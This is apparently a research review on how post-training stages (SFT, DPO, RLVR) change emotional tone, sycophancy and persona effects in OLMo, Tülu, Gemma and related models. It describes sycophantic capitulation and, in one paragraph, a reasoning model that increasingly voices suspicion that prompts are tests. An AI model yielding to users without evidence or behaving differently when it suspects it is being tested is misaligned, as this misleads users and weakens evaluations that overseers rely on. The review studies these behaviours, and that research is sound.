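
The greatest risk in comparing the base model with later checkpoints is that SFT teaches the model how to do the test. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a clear example unrelated to emotion. Each trial lists several names with a task for each, adds some distracting text and ends with "The task for [name] is:". The model passes if it ranks the right task above the other candidates. On 400 trials, the base model of OLMo 2 7B failed 194 times, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the final model 48.

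SFT accounts for 136 of the 146 failures that disappeared, or 93%. SFT may have improved the model's memory or its ability to answer from information it already held, and calling this a memory test would assume the first explanation. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a simple classifier to identify the right task from the model's internal activations. On the base model, the classifier's accuracy was 0.787, although the model's own answers were right only about half the time. The base model evidently held some of the information but didn't turn it into an answer. The classifier's accuracy rose to 0.953 after SFT, so the two explanations can't be separated cleanly. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of a training objective.

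The prompt in this test is a plain sentence to complete, with no chat markers. Giving every checkpoint a prompt format that works for the base model is therefore not enough to rule out the problem.

Ariel and Laban found something similar with emotional prompts. In one part of their benchmark, users want only comfort, and a model fails if it offers unsolicited solutions. In OLMo 2 7B, most of the drop in these failures came at SFT. Ariel and Laban think this reflects the model learning to follow instructions, since the base model had been continuing the text instead of replying. If so, the drop doesn't show that SFT made the model more empathetic.

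Separately scoring whether each text is a reply at all, at every checkpoint and before anyone looks at its tone, would catch much of this. In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the base model's 60 frustrated texts are angry messages from imaginary users. If those are no longer counted as frustrated replies, the base model's rate is 15%, SFT's effect shrinks from −18 points to −3, and DPO, at −7, becomes the stage that reduced frustration most.

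## What changes at each stage of the OLMo and Tülu models

The most direct evidence on how each stage changes emotional language in these models comes from a study of assistants that comfort people instead of helping them. Ariel and Laban call this failure goal displacement, a term adapted from organisational sociology. They built the Goal Displacement Benchmark to measure it and tested OLMo 2 7B as a base model, after SFT and after DPO. Other studies follow OLMo or Tülu models through the same stages but measure behaviour that only resembles emotional language, such as giving in to a user who disagrees. Those results suggest what to look for but can't replace measuring tone directly.

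### How the benchmark works

Ariel and Laban wrote 230 requests for advice about health, money, careers, relationships and similar matters. The requests fall into four types, depending on whether they show distress and whether they contain a hard constraint, meaning a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong.

| Type of message | Number | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and a constraint | 65 | A frightened person with type 1 diabetes has no insurance | Comfort replaces practical help |
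| Constraint only | 65 | A 52-year-old accountant wants to become a neurosurgeon | Encouragement replaces the bad news |
| Distress only | 35 | Someone who lost $40,000 in cryptocurrency feels stupid | Unrequested problem-solving replaces comfort |
| Neither | 65 | An ordinary request for advice | Supportive talk replaces the answer |

Raters use the *deletion test* to judge whether comfort has replaced help. They imagine the answer without the sentences that only reassure, validate or vaguely encourage. In one of Ariel and Laban's examples, a person who has just lost a job is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. If the remaining advice is to file for unemployment today and work out monthly spending, the answer passes, however kind the deleted sentences were. If the answer was only about taking time to process the news and leaning on friends, it fails because almost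 nothing remains.

An answer scores 0 or 1 if the remainder is a complete reply, 2 if it is noticeably thin and 3 if hardly anything is left. For messages with distress but no constraint, a high score instead means that problem-solving has crowded out the comfort the person wanted.

Each OLMo checkpoint answered every message once, without a system prompt. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 scored the answers, and an average score of 2 or more counted as a failure.

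### Comfort in place of help

The first three columns of figures give the share of answers that failed, and the last two give the stage effects in percentage points.

| Type of message | Base | After SFT | After DPO | SFT effect | DPO effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and a constraint | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% | 0.0 | −38.5 |
| Constraint only | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% | −4.6 | −3.1 |
| Distress only | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% | −60.0 | +2.9 |
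| Neither | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0 | −13.8 |
| All 230 messages | 35.2% | 24.8% | 9.6% | −10.4 | −15.2 |

When a distressed user also had a practical problem, the base model offered comfort instead of help in 34 of 65 answers. The count stayed at 34 after SFT and fell to 9 after DPO. A fall that large would be unlikely by chance (McNemar test, p < 0.001). The bottom row doesn't show this pattern because it averages different failures, which makes SFT and DPO look about equally important.

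The SFT effect of zero is a net figure, though. Ariel and Laban report p = 0.85 for that step. When the totals are equal, their version of the McNemar test has a statistic of one divided by the number of messages whose label changed, so a p-value of 0.85 means that 28 labels changed, 14 in each direction. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since each checkpoint answered only once and with some randomness, but SFT still changed the outcome for many messages without improving the average.

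Part of the DPO effect may come from making answers more coherent. Messages with neither distress nor a constraint give a model no particular reason to retreat into comfort, yet 9 of 65 answers to them failed after SFT and none did after DPO. Ariel and Laban attribute such failures to incoherent or non-conversational text, which the judges score as displacement. If DPO removed the same amount of incoherence from the answers to distressed users with constraints, its effect on retreating into comfort would be closer to 25 percentage points than 38.

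That subtraction is rough because incoherence evidently affects answers to some types of message more than others. Incoherent text should also cause failures on constraint-only messages, but only 4.6% of those answers failed after SFT. There is no separate coherence score to show how often the answers to distressed users were incoherent.

Ariel and Laban also checked the judges by hand, scoring 25 answers from each checkpoint. They chose the sample so that GPT-4.1 had marked about half the answers from every checkpoint as failures. On the two researchers' average scores, 6 of the base model's answers failed, 8 of the SFT model's and 1 of the DPO model's, so the main improvement again came at DPO. GPT-4.1 may have been too harsh on the DPO model, since the researchers upheld very few of its failure labels there. If so, the true fall may be larger than the judges found. But the researchers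 differed about the size of the change, with one counting 10 failures after SFT and 6 after DPO, and the other 11 and 3. These counts also mix all the message types, so they don't directly confirm the fall from 52.3% to 13.8%.

Two other model families changed in the same direction. For distressed users with a constraint, the failure rate was 46.2% in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.3% in the assistant. Between two successive versions of Mistral's 7B assistant, it fell from 29.2% to 12.3%. The Qwen comparison covers all of post-training, and the Mistral one compares two finished assistants, so neither isolates the effect of DPO. The evidence for DPO's role comes from a single training run of OLMo 2 at one size.

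Ariel and Laban did not test Tülu 3, but they did test the 8B assistant that Meta built on the same Llama 3.1 base model. Human raters judged that it failed on 26.2% of these messages. Running the benchmark on the public Tülu 3 checkpoints would be an easy way to find out whether the DPO effect appears in a second model family.

### Users who only want comfort

For users in distress who had no practical problem to solve, most of the change came at SFT. The base model failed on 32 of 35 messages, the SFT model on 11 and the DPO model on 12. Ariel and Laban attribute the drop at SFT to OLMo learning to reply at all, not to better judgment about warmth.

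Messages from people who only want comfort are especially hard for a base model because they often don't contain a question. In one, someone has found an old dissertation while moving house. If the model just continues the story, the judges mark the reply as a failure because it offers no comfort, even though it gives no advice.

The results for Qwen support this explanation. Its base model failed on 42.9% of the same messages, less than half of OLMo's rate, yet the Qwen assistant and the OLMo DPO model both ended at 34.3%. The apparent benefit of post-training was 57 percentage points for OLMo and 9 for Qwen, mostly because the base models' failure rates were so different. The judges were also least consistent on the OLMo base model, with scores within one point of each other for 77% of its answers, compared with 93% after SFT and 98% after DPO.

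The later figures are easier to interpret because the model does reply after DPO. It still offers unwanted solutions to about a third of the users who came for comfort. DPO greatly increased practical help for users who needed it, but unwanted advice rose by only one message. With only 35 messages, the benchmark could miss a moderate increase, but there is no sign of a large one.

Post-training does not inevitably produce the habit either. Among the finished assistants that people scored, the failure rate on these messages ranged from 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.9% for one version of Mistral 7B.

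### More help doesn't mean less warmth

The benchmark doesn't measure how warm an answer is. Suppose the SFT model answers the person who lost a job with only four sentences of sympathy, and the DPO model writes the same four sentences and adds five practical steps. The first answer fails and the second passes, although both express the same amount of empathy for the user. An answer with the five steps and no sympathy would also pass. The fall from 52.3% to 13.8% could therefore occur whether DPO made OLMo warmer, colder or neither.

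First-person affect has no separate score either. "Reading this made me sad" would probably count as a supportive sentence and be deleted in the deletion test along with "I'm so sorry". Denials of feelings are also not recorded.

Raters already have to identify the supportive sentences in order to ignore them, so they could also count them, which would fill part of this gap. Comparing those counts and the total length of the answers across checkpoints would show whether DPO reduced the supportive language or only added help.

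### A close comparison: answering as someone else

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a model's answers change when the prompt describes the person it should answer as. The model only chooses between A and B, so there is no emotional language to score. The study is still a useful comparison because some descriptions concern emotional character, such as "After setbacks, you generally recover quickly", and because it covers every post-training stage of OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B.

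For each question, Zhou and colleagues changed one detail of the person and measured how far the log odds of answering A moved. Call this shift x before a training stage and y after it. They did this for 57 attributes, such as age, risk tolerance and empathy, and then asked whether one multiplier g could describe what the stage did to all of them:

y ≈ g × x

To judge the fit, they used questions that had played no part in choosing g. Leaving out the weights that balance the different topics, the measure is

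R = Σ(y − gx)² / Σ(y − x)²

The denominator is the error from assuming that the stage changed nothing. An R near 0 means that the stage mostly multiplied every persona effect by the same factor, and an R near 1 means that a single multiplier explains almost none of the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being old and being religious each shift an answer by 1 before training. If both shifts become 1.8, the stage has rescaled them. If one becomes 3 and the other 0.6, the average is still 1.8, but the stage has reorganised the effects by changing their relative sizes.

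| Model | R from base to SFT | R from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.633 | 0.308 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.966 | 0.274 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.636 | 0.219 |

In all three models, SFT reorganised the persona effects more, and DPO came closer to rescaling them. In OLMo 3, where the SFT step here combines the Think and Instruct rounds, DPO multiplied the overall strength of the effects by 1.80, and the best single multiplier left a remainder of 0.453, compared with 0.876 for SFT. The total change, relative to the size of the effects at the start of each stage, was similar at SFT (0.892) and DPO (0.868), so a smaller change at DPO can't explain why a single multiplier describes it better. SFT strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

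The factor of 1.80 doesn't necessarily mean that DPO made OLMo 3 a better actor, because a model that became more confident in all its choices would also show larger shifts in log odds. Rescaling alone doesn't fully explain DPO's effect, though, since 22% to 31% of the error remained.

In the Ariel and Laban results, SFT left the average failure rate for distressed users with constraints unchanged, while DPO cut it sharply. This doesn't seem to fit an extension of the persona finding to tone, in which SFT would decide which situations call for an emotional reply and DPO would decide how strong the reply should be. The two findings don't contradict each other, though, because the persona measure takes the difference between two versions of a prompt, so anything a stage does equally to both versions cancels out. The measure can detect a change in whom the model treats differently, but it cannot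 detect an overall change in warmth, such as DPO making OLMo equally more sympathetic to everyone.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) also uses the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. It compares how models and people organise emotion concepts, which is separate from the emotional language a model writes.

### A close comparison: giving in to the user

*Sycophancy* is yielding to a user's opinion without new evidence. This social behaviour may well come with a soothing tone, but it isn't a measure of emotional language, because a model can yield coldly or disagree with great sympathy.

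Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed it through 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. One of their trials uses a story in which someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The measure of capitulation is

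probability of switching after the opposite opinion − probability of switching after the neutral remark

The subtraction matters because models often switch for no reason. At the end of the first phase of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, the average chance of switching after a neutral remark was 46%.

In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions was added. It was 0.54 in the finished base model. Post-training then lowered it in the Instruct line and raised it in the Think line, by roughly 0.15 or less each. So the largest jump came before SFT, and a comparison starting from the base model would not show it. It is unknown whether comforting language also arrives with the midtraining data.

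Huang and Cai also looked at which questions a model gives in on, and post-training mattered much more here. They used each earlier checkpoint to predict the final model's pattern of yielding over 240 stories. Their score is the share of prediction error that the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding removes, beyond what its answers without pressure already explain. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15, the SFT checkpoint 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. In the Think line, the SFT checkpoint already scored 0.89 and the DPO checkpoint 0.91. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while a different assistant trained from the same base model removed only 19%.

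The average rate of a behaviour can therefore stay stable while the prompts that produce it change greatly, as happened with the 28 messages whose label changed when OLMo 2 went through SFT. Two checkpoints could comfort users equally often but in response to quite different messages. A study of tone should report which prompts changed as well as the overall rate.

Sycophancy follows a different pattern on another measure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled at DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Huang and Cai found that capitulation in the Instruct line was lower at the end of training than in the base model. The results may differ partly because the first compares DPO with SFT, while the second compares the final model with the base model. They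 also concern different behaviours, since a model can agree with a user without abandoning an earlier answer. Either test alone would therefore give an incomplete account of how post-training changes "sycophancy", and the term "warmth" is even vaguer.

The same work shows that the result depends on the preference data. DPO led to less sycophantic agreement when it used pairs that a GPT model had judged than when it used pairs that matched a large Qwen model's responses with a small one's.

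*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) is another reason not to expect each stage to change a separate set of behaviours. It tracks unintended habits that Tülu 3 picked up from its SFT data through the later checkpoints. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken. If a standard phrase of sympathy behaves like these habits, it will probably survive DPO and reinforcement learning, though perhaps at a very different frequency.

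### What is known about reinforcement learning

Literature searches found no direct measurement of emotional language at the RLVR checkpoints of OLMo or Tülu. Ariel and Laban stopped at DPO, although the final OLMo 2 7B assistant is public. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders included a calm OLMo assistant that had gone through reinforcement learning in their prefill experiments, but they compared it only with its base model. The evidence on this stage therefore comes from how the rewards work and from other kinds of behaviour.

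The rewards used to train OLMo 2 can do very little to change its tone. The rerun by Banaei and colleagues shows one indirect way they might. In that rerun, an answer that doesn't end properly earns nothing, even if it contains the right solution. Answers that run out of space therefore earn nothing, so training may discourage very long answers, including long consolations. But the prompts are maths problems and checkable instructions, so long consolations must be rare anyway.

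Social bias changes little during this stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tested OLMo 2 1B on 1,677 pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one with its opposite, and counted the pairs in which the model gave the stereotype a higher probability after adjusting for length. The model favored the stereotype in 991 pairs after SFT and 1,005 after DPO. The count stayed between 994 and 1,004 at 26 checkpoints during the two rounds of RLVR.

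This is rather weak evidence that RLVR leaves a model's social behaviour unchanged. The figure for the released base model was 986, so SFT and DPO hardly changed it either. A measurement that barely responds to any post-training stage can't show that RLVR has an unusually small effect. The test also scores ready-made sentences, not the text a model writes, where a change in tone would show up.

The persona study is a better test because SFT and DPO changed its measurements substantially. Zhou and colleagues calculated how well they could predict the final model's persona effects by assuming that the last stage changed nothing. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the scores were 0.977 for OLMo 2, 0.990 for OLMo 3 Instruct and 0.982 for Tülu 3. The same assumption scored between 0.615 and 0.663 for the SFT stage. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a single multiplier explains almost none of the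 change in the last stage, so R is close to 1, as it was for OLMo 3's SFT stage. However, the last stage changed too little for its high R to be a sign of reorganisation.

The sycophancy results mostly agree. The DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B already predicted over 90% of the final pattern on Huang and Cai's score. For the five RL-Zero models, which skip SFT, the base checkpoint scored between 0.33 and 0.94, compared with 0.15 or less in the ordinary training routes. Reinforcement learning alone can evidently leave much of the base model's pattern in place, although the wide range shows that it doesn't always.

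The clearest exception is OLMo 3.1 32B Think, which differs from OLMo 3 32B Think only in its longer reinforcement learning. The newer model writes in its reasoning that a prompt might be a test about twice as often. On 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, the rate rose by about half on average between step 50 and step 2,300. The rise was uneven, and the rate at least doubled on one benchmark.

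Expressions of suspicion about being tested changed a good deal during training that had no explicit reward for them. Such suspicion, like sycophancy, is not an emotion, but training could also change expressions of doubt or frustration in this way, particularly in a long reasoning trace that no one has trained to sound polite. OLMo 2's stability doesn't rule this out, because OLMo 3's reinforcement learning gives tone more room to change.

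In the Think line, voiced suspicion became common with SFT, fell sharply at DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. The SFT data are an obvious reason for the initial rise. On 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the SFT and preference data for the 7B model, 21% of the demonstrations from DeepSeek R1 contain such suspicion, compared with 8% of the chosen answers in the preference pairs and 1.6% of the rejected ones.

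The fall in suspicion at DPO is harder to explain. DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen ones voice suspicion more often, so training should have increased it. The chosen answers do contain less suspicion than the demonstrations, but that doesn't explain the fall well, because DPO doesn't simply imitate the chosen answers. Perhaps the model learned from some other difference between the answers that was correlated with suspicion. Likewise, counting sympathetic phrases in the chosen and rejected answers may not predict even the direction of the change in emotional language.

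Reinforcement learning can also be used to change empathy deliberately. *RLVER* (2025) used an emotion score as the reward and made a 7B model from a different family considerably more empathetic. If emotional language turns out to be stable during RLVR in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the likely reason is what Ai2 chose to reward, since the method can change emotional language.

The missing measurements would take little work. Running the 230 messages through the final OLMo 2 7B assistant would add the RLVR stage to Ariel and Laban's results. Scoring OLMo 3 and 3.1 32B Think on the same emotional prompts would test the effect of a much longer RLVR run.

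## Why demonstrations and preference pairs act differently

In OLMo 2 7B, DPO sharply reduced comfort offered in place of practical help and SFT did not, though the difference in data could be the reason. The method could matter too, because SFT and DPO minimise different formulas. Several groups have used SFT, DPO or both to change a model's emotional language on purpose.

### The two losses

Training changes a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. In SFT, the loss is

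L_SFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, y is the demonstrated answer, and θ is the model's weights. The term π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives exactly that answer. Since a model writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. E is the average over the training examples, log is the natural logarithm, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the probability rises.

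DPO works with two answers to the same prompt, the chosen answer y_w (for "winner") and the rejected answer y_l (for "loser"):

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β × gap)]

gap = log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO, so each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The gap is zero at the start and grows when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which must be positive. With a larger β, a smaller gap is enough to bring the loss close to zero, so the model tends to end training closer to where it started.

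SFT reinforces every word of a demonstration, including any apology it opens with. For a preference pair, DPO's update to the weights is the SFT update for the chosen answer minus the SFT update for the rejected one, scaled down if the model already separates the two well. If both answers begin with the same apology, its contributions to the two updates cancel, so DPO puts no direct pressure on it.

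### One calm answer and one distressed answer

Suppose a user has just rejected a model's answer to a puzzle for the third time. The model now gives one specific calm answer with probability 0.20, one specific distressed answer with probability 0.30, and something else the rest of the time. These numbers are invented, and real probabilities of whole answers are tiny, but the arithmetic is the same. SFT uses the calm answer as the demonstration. DPO uses it as the chosen answer and the distressed one as the rejected answer. The table uses β = 0.1 and shows three ways training might change the probabilities.

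| | Calm | Distressed | Anything else | SFT loss | DPO gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Calm rises, distressed stays | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.659 |
| Both rise | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.667 |
| Both fall | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 1.90 | 2.01 | 0.597 |

Doubling the calm answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.40 lowers the SFT loss from 1.61 to 0.92. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other answers must lose 0.20 in total, but the SFT loss has no term for the distressed answer. The loss is 0.92 whether that answer stays at 0.30 or rises to 0.35. Training on calm answers may well make distressed ones rarer, since it leaves less probability for all other answers, but this side effect depends on how the model generalises.

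The DPO loss does depend on the distressed answer, and it is lower when that answer's probability stays the same than when it rises. The loss is lowest in the bottom row, where the calm answer has become less likely than it was before training. The gap still widened because the distressed answer fell much further, to a tenth of its old probability. Most of the probability has gone to answers outside the pair, and the loss places no direct limit on their tone, so a wider gap doesn't guarantee more answers like the chosen one. A developer would need to track the two probabilities separately to find out whether this happens in a real training run.

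### Training the distress out of Gemma

Soligo and colleagues tried both methods to reduce Gemma 3 27B's frustration under repeated rejection. To collect calm answers to impossible number puzzles, they first added reassurance to the prompts, such as telling Gemma that it is "naturally calm and centered". In three-turn conversations, the reassurance lowered its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of answers still showed high frustration. They kept the conversations in which every answer scored 0 or 1, then deleted the reassurance so that the training data showed Gemma staying calm without it.

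The DPO data paired calm answers with answers to the same puzzle, at the same turn, that scored 3 or more. The SFT data contained calm answers without paired alternatives, mixed with ordinary instruction data to protect the model's general abilities. Both methods trained small add-on matrices of the same rank (LoRA adapters) and left the original weights fixed.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Calm answers | 650 | 280 |
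| Other data | 500 ordinary instruction examples | 280 frustrated answers |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Weight updates, from the batch size of 8 | about 288 | 35 |

SFT failed to reduce frustration even on number puzzles like those in its training data. In a second attempt, Soligo and colleagues generated the calm answers with a prompt describing an expert teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible. Frustration rose slightly after SFT on those answers, mostly on simple factual and opinion questions. In eight-turn conversations about number puzzles, both SFT models still produced answers that scored 9 for frustration.

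After DPO, the average share of high-frustration answers fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to ordinary requests, users who were insulting, and conversations more than twice as long as any in the training data. It also held when an auditor model spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. In those tests, Gemma's negative-emotion scores dropped to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, although OLMo still scored lower. Gemma's performance on maths, science and emotional understanding did not drop.

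About 88% of the rejected answers scored 3 or 4, below the threshold for high frustration, and only eight of the 280 scored 7 or more. Gemma's later answers depend heavily on how much frustration its earlier ones expressed, so DPO may have prevented severe outbursts by removing the milder frustration that leads to them.

DPO did little to stop an outburst that had already begun. When Soligo and colleagues had the retrained model continue extremely distressed text, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, about the same share as for the base model. The preference pairs mostly taught Gemma not to start expressing distress. They contained very few examples of severe distress from which it could have learned to recover.

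### Longer answers explain only part of the failure

Soligo and colleagues think the longer answers after SFT partly explain why it failed. The average answer to the factual and opinion questions grew from 321 words to 481 with the first SFT dataset and 704 with the teacher dataset. Frustration on these questions rose only in the model trained on the teacher dataset. DPO barely changed the length of answers, which averaged 433 words on the puzzles (447 before) and 342 on the questions (321 before).

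Excluding numbers and symbols, the average puzzle answer grew from about 220 words to 490 and 740 in the two SFT models. If both models stayed at 35% high frustration and every word carried the same small risk of an outburst, a rough estimate of their rates at Gemma's original length would be 18% and 12%. On these assumptions, SFT may have made each sentence a good deal calmer, but the extra sentences offset the improvement. Even so, 12% is forty times the DPO model's 0.3%, so length can't account for most of the difference between the methods.

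Gemma's answers became longer even though the demonstrations were shorter than its usual answers, so the extra length did not come from copying long demonstrations either. The calm answers averaged 380 words in the first dataset and 488 in the teacher dataset, while Gemma's usual answers to the same puzzles averaged 698. The higher share of prose is easier to explain, because prose made up 69% and 79% of the demonstrations, compared with 46% of Gemma's usual answers.

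### Calm answers that weren't very calm

Another possible explanation is that some of the chosen answers in the training examples still contain the self-reproach that often comes before an outburst. In one, Gemma writes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Another begins "You are absolutely right to keep pressing me!" and then admits that Gemma is clearly struggling. The judge gave both a frustration score of 0, and they are calm compared with Gemma's outbursts.

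If the SFT demonstrations were similar, SFT made this self-reproach more likely along with everything else in them. In DPO, much of the self-reproach would cancel. The rejected partner of that second answer begins "You are absolutely right to push me" and then says that the model is deeply frustrated with itself. If both answers follow the same conversation, the first five words, which they share, add nothing to the gap, and training acts on the words where the answers differ. This explanation fits the loss and the examples, but Soligo and colleagues did not test it. SFT on the same answers with the apologies edited out would be a good test.

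Jhaveri and colleagues saw something similar without training. They put 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure into Gemma's prompt, and the model responded with negative emotion. Even calm replies to complaints bring up complaints and failure, which may have influenced Gemma more than the calm tone did.

The comparison between SFT and DPO on Gemma doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the data and settings also differed. SFT had more calm answers, eight times as many updates and twice the learning rate, so undertraining probably doesn't explain its failure. It may have had too much training, or the ordinary instruction data may have changed Gemma's style. DPO also had 280 examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacked. Running SFT on only the 280 chosen answers, for the same 35 updates as DPO, would come closer to isolating the effect of the loss.

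### Where demonstrations do change emotional language

Despite the failure on Gemma, SFT has reduced frustration in the same model. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, narrated in a calm tone, plus 1,500 examples in which it finds and fixes a planted error. Before this fine-tuning, rejection raised Gemma's frustration by 2.2 to 4.3 points compared with the control conversations, depending on the setting. The fine-tuning cut that rise by 1.78 points (95% interval 1.12 to 2.46).

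The calm tone may not have been what reduced Gemma's frustration. Neutral narration with the same error-fixing examples cut the rise in frustration by 1.20 points, and calm narration without them cut it by 1.18. Jhaveri and colleagues found no significant difference due to tone. They can conclude at most that practice at solving ordinary problems methodically made Gemma less frustrated, and that a calm voice might have added a little. When all the models continued identical conversations with seven rejections, frustration fell from 4.63 by 1.47 points with calm narration and by 0.68 with neutral narration. Tone may therefore have had some effect, but the comparison wasn't designed to test the difference between the two.

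Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the largest success for SFT on this problem in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They collected conversations in which repeated rejection had made Gemma 3 27B highly frustrated, and trained it to give calm answers at those points instead. Gemma itself wrote the calm answers, which were then partly edited for tone. On held-out maths puzzles, average frustration over 20 turns fell from 4.50 to 0.54. SFT alone can therefore nearly eliminate the behaviour that it failed to reduce in the earlier experiment.

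SFT also works well for adding warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used 15,870 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on the same answers rewritten to be warm. GPT-4o then scored the empathy of the models' responses on a counselling benchmark.

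| Model | Before SFT | SFT on original answers | SFT on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Both versions learned from the same conversations, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the rewriting. It is about one point or more for every model. Comparing warm SFT only with the starting model would have hidden this difference for Qwen, which gained only 0.05 from warm SFT but lost 0.91 when trained on the same conversations in their original tone.

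In a separate test, Shi and colleagues used six empathy measures, four of which they had trained themselves, to score three versions of each model: the starting model, one trained to be warm everywhere, and one trained to vary its tone with the subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support. The version that was warm everywhere scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the other, on one measure for Qwen, it scored 0.005 below the starting model. Training for a varied tone raised empathy scores in some models and lowered them in others. None of the 18 comparisons included a preference-tuned model, so they show that SFT can increase warmth but not that it does so better than DPO. Results on the counselling benchmark were also less uniform after training on a smaller dataset of 4,803 warm examples, with Qwen's score falling from 3.95 to 3.56.

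In their work on *StageWell*, a collection of Chinese support conversations for everyday distress, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied SFT and then DPO to four models. A judge model rated how well each reply acknowledged the user's emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.81 to 4.09 with SFT and then to 4.18 with DPO. The gain from SFT ranged from 0.51 to 2.49 across the models, while DPO added between 0.07 and 0.10 in each. The largest SFT gain was in a Gemma model that, before training, scored only 1.51 and had a critical fault in more than half of its conversations.

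SFT and DPO were not compared under equal conditions, so the fourteenfold difference in their empathy gains doesn't mean SFT is fourteen times as effective at teaching empathy. Scores already averaged above 4 when DPO began, which left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues also did much less training with DPO. SFT made three passes over 12,445 examples, while DPO made one pass over 1,849 pairs at a learning rate one hundredth as large. Only 408 of those pairs corrected a lack of emotional acknowledgement. The others dealt with problems such as unrealistic advice or unnatural Chinese.

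### What could reconcile these results

A demonstration can contain warmth. If every answer in a dataset opens with sympathy, SFT directly raises the probability of sympathetic openings. Calm is mostly the absence of distress, and a calm answer can still contain apologies, effort and admissions of failure. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of these, without any signal that the answer was chosen because it lacked an outburst. A preference pair can supply that signal by including an outburst in the rejected answer.

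This explains why SFT does well in the warmth experiments and badly in the first Gemma experiment, but it fits less easily with the other two Gemma experiments, where SFT reduced frustration without any rejected answers. The content of the demonstrations may be the reason. Correct solutions to ordinary maths problems leave little reason for apology, so imitating them would not reinforce self-reproach. Gautam and colleagues placed calm answers in the conversations that had led to severe frustration, and edited the tone of those answers.

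The conversations around the demonstrations also differed. Soligo and colleagues used SFT conversations of up to three turns in which all of Gemma's earlier answers were calm. Their SFT models were never trained to give a calm answer after an upset one, which a model must do once its frustration has started to build. The demonstrations used by Gautam and colleagues covered those later stages. But the DPO pairs also came from the first three turns, yet DPO still worked in conversations of eight turns. The choice of conversations may explain why one use of SFT succeeded and another failed, but it can't by itself explain why DPO needed so little data.

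Some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Soligo and colleagues mainly report the share of answers that score at least 5, while Jhaveri and colleagues report an average score after subtracting the score for a control conversation. If a model's frustrated answers all dropped from 8 to 6, its average would improve a lot but the share would stay the same. To settle this, someone would have to test all the retrained Gemma models on the same conversations.

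### Evidence from values and opinions

Two larger studies compare the methods under more controlled conditions. Both measure the values or opinions a model expresses, not its emotional language, so they can show how the methods behave but not what happens to tone.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They repeated this at many checkpoints during SFT and preference tuning. For preference tuning, they used DPO, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the model).

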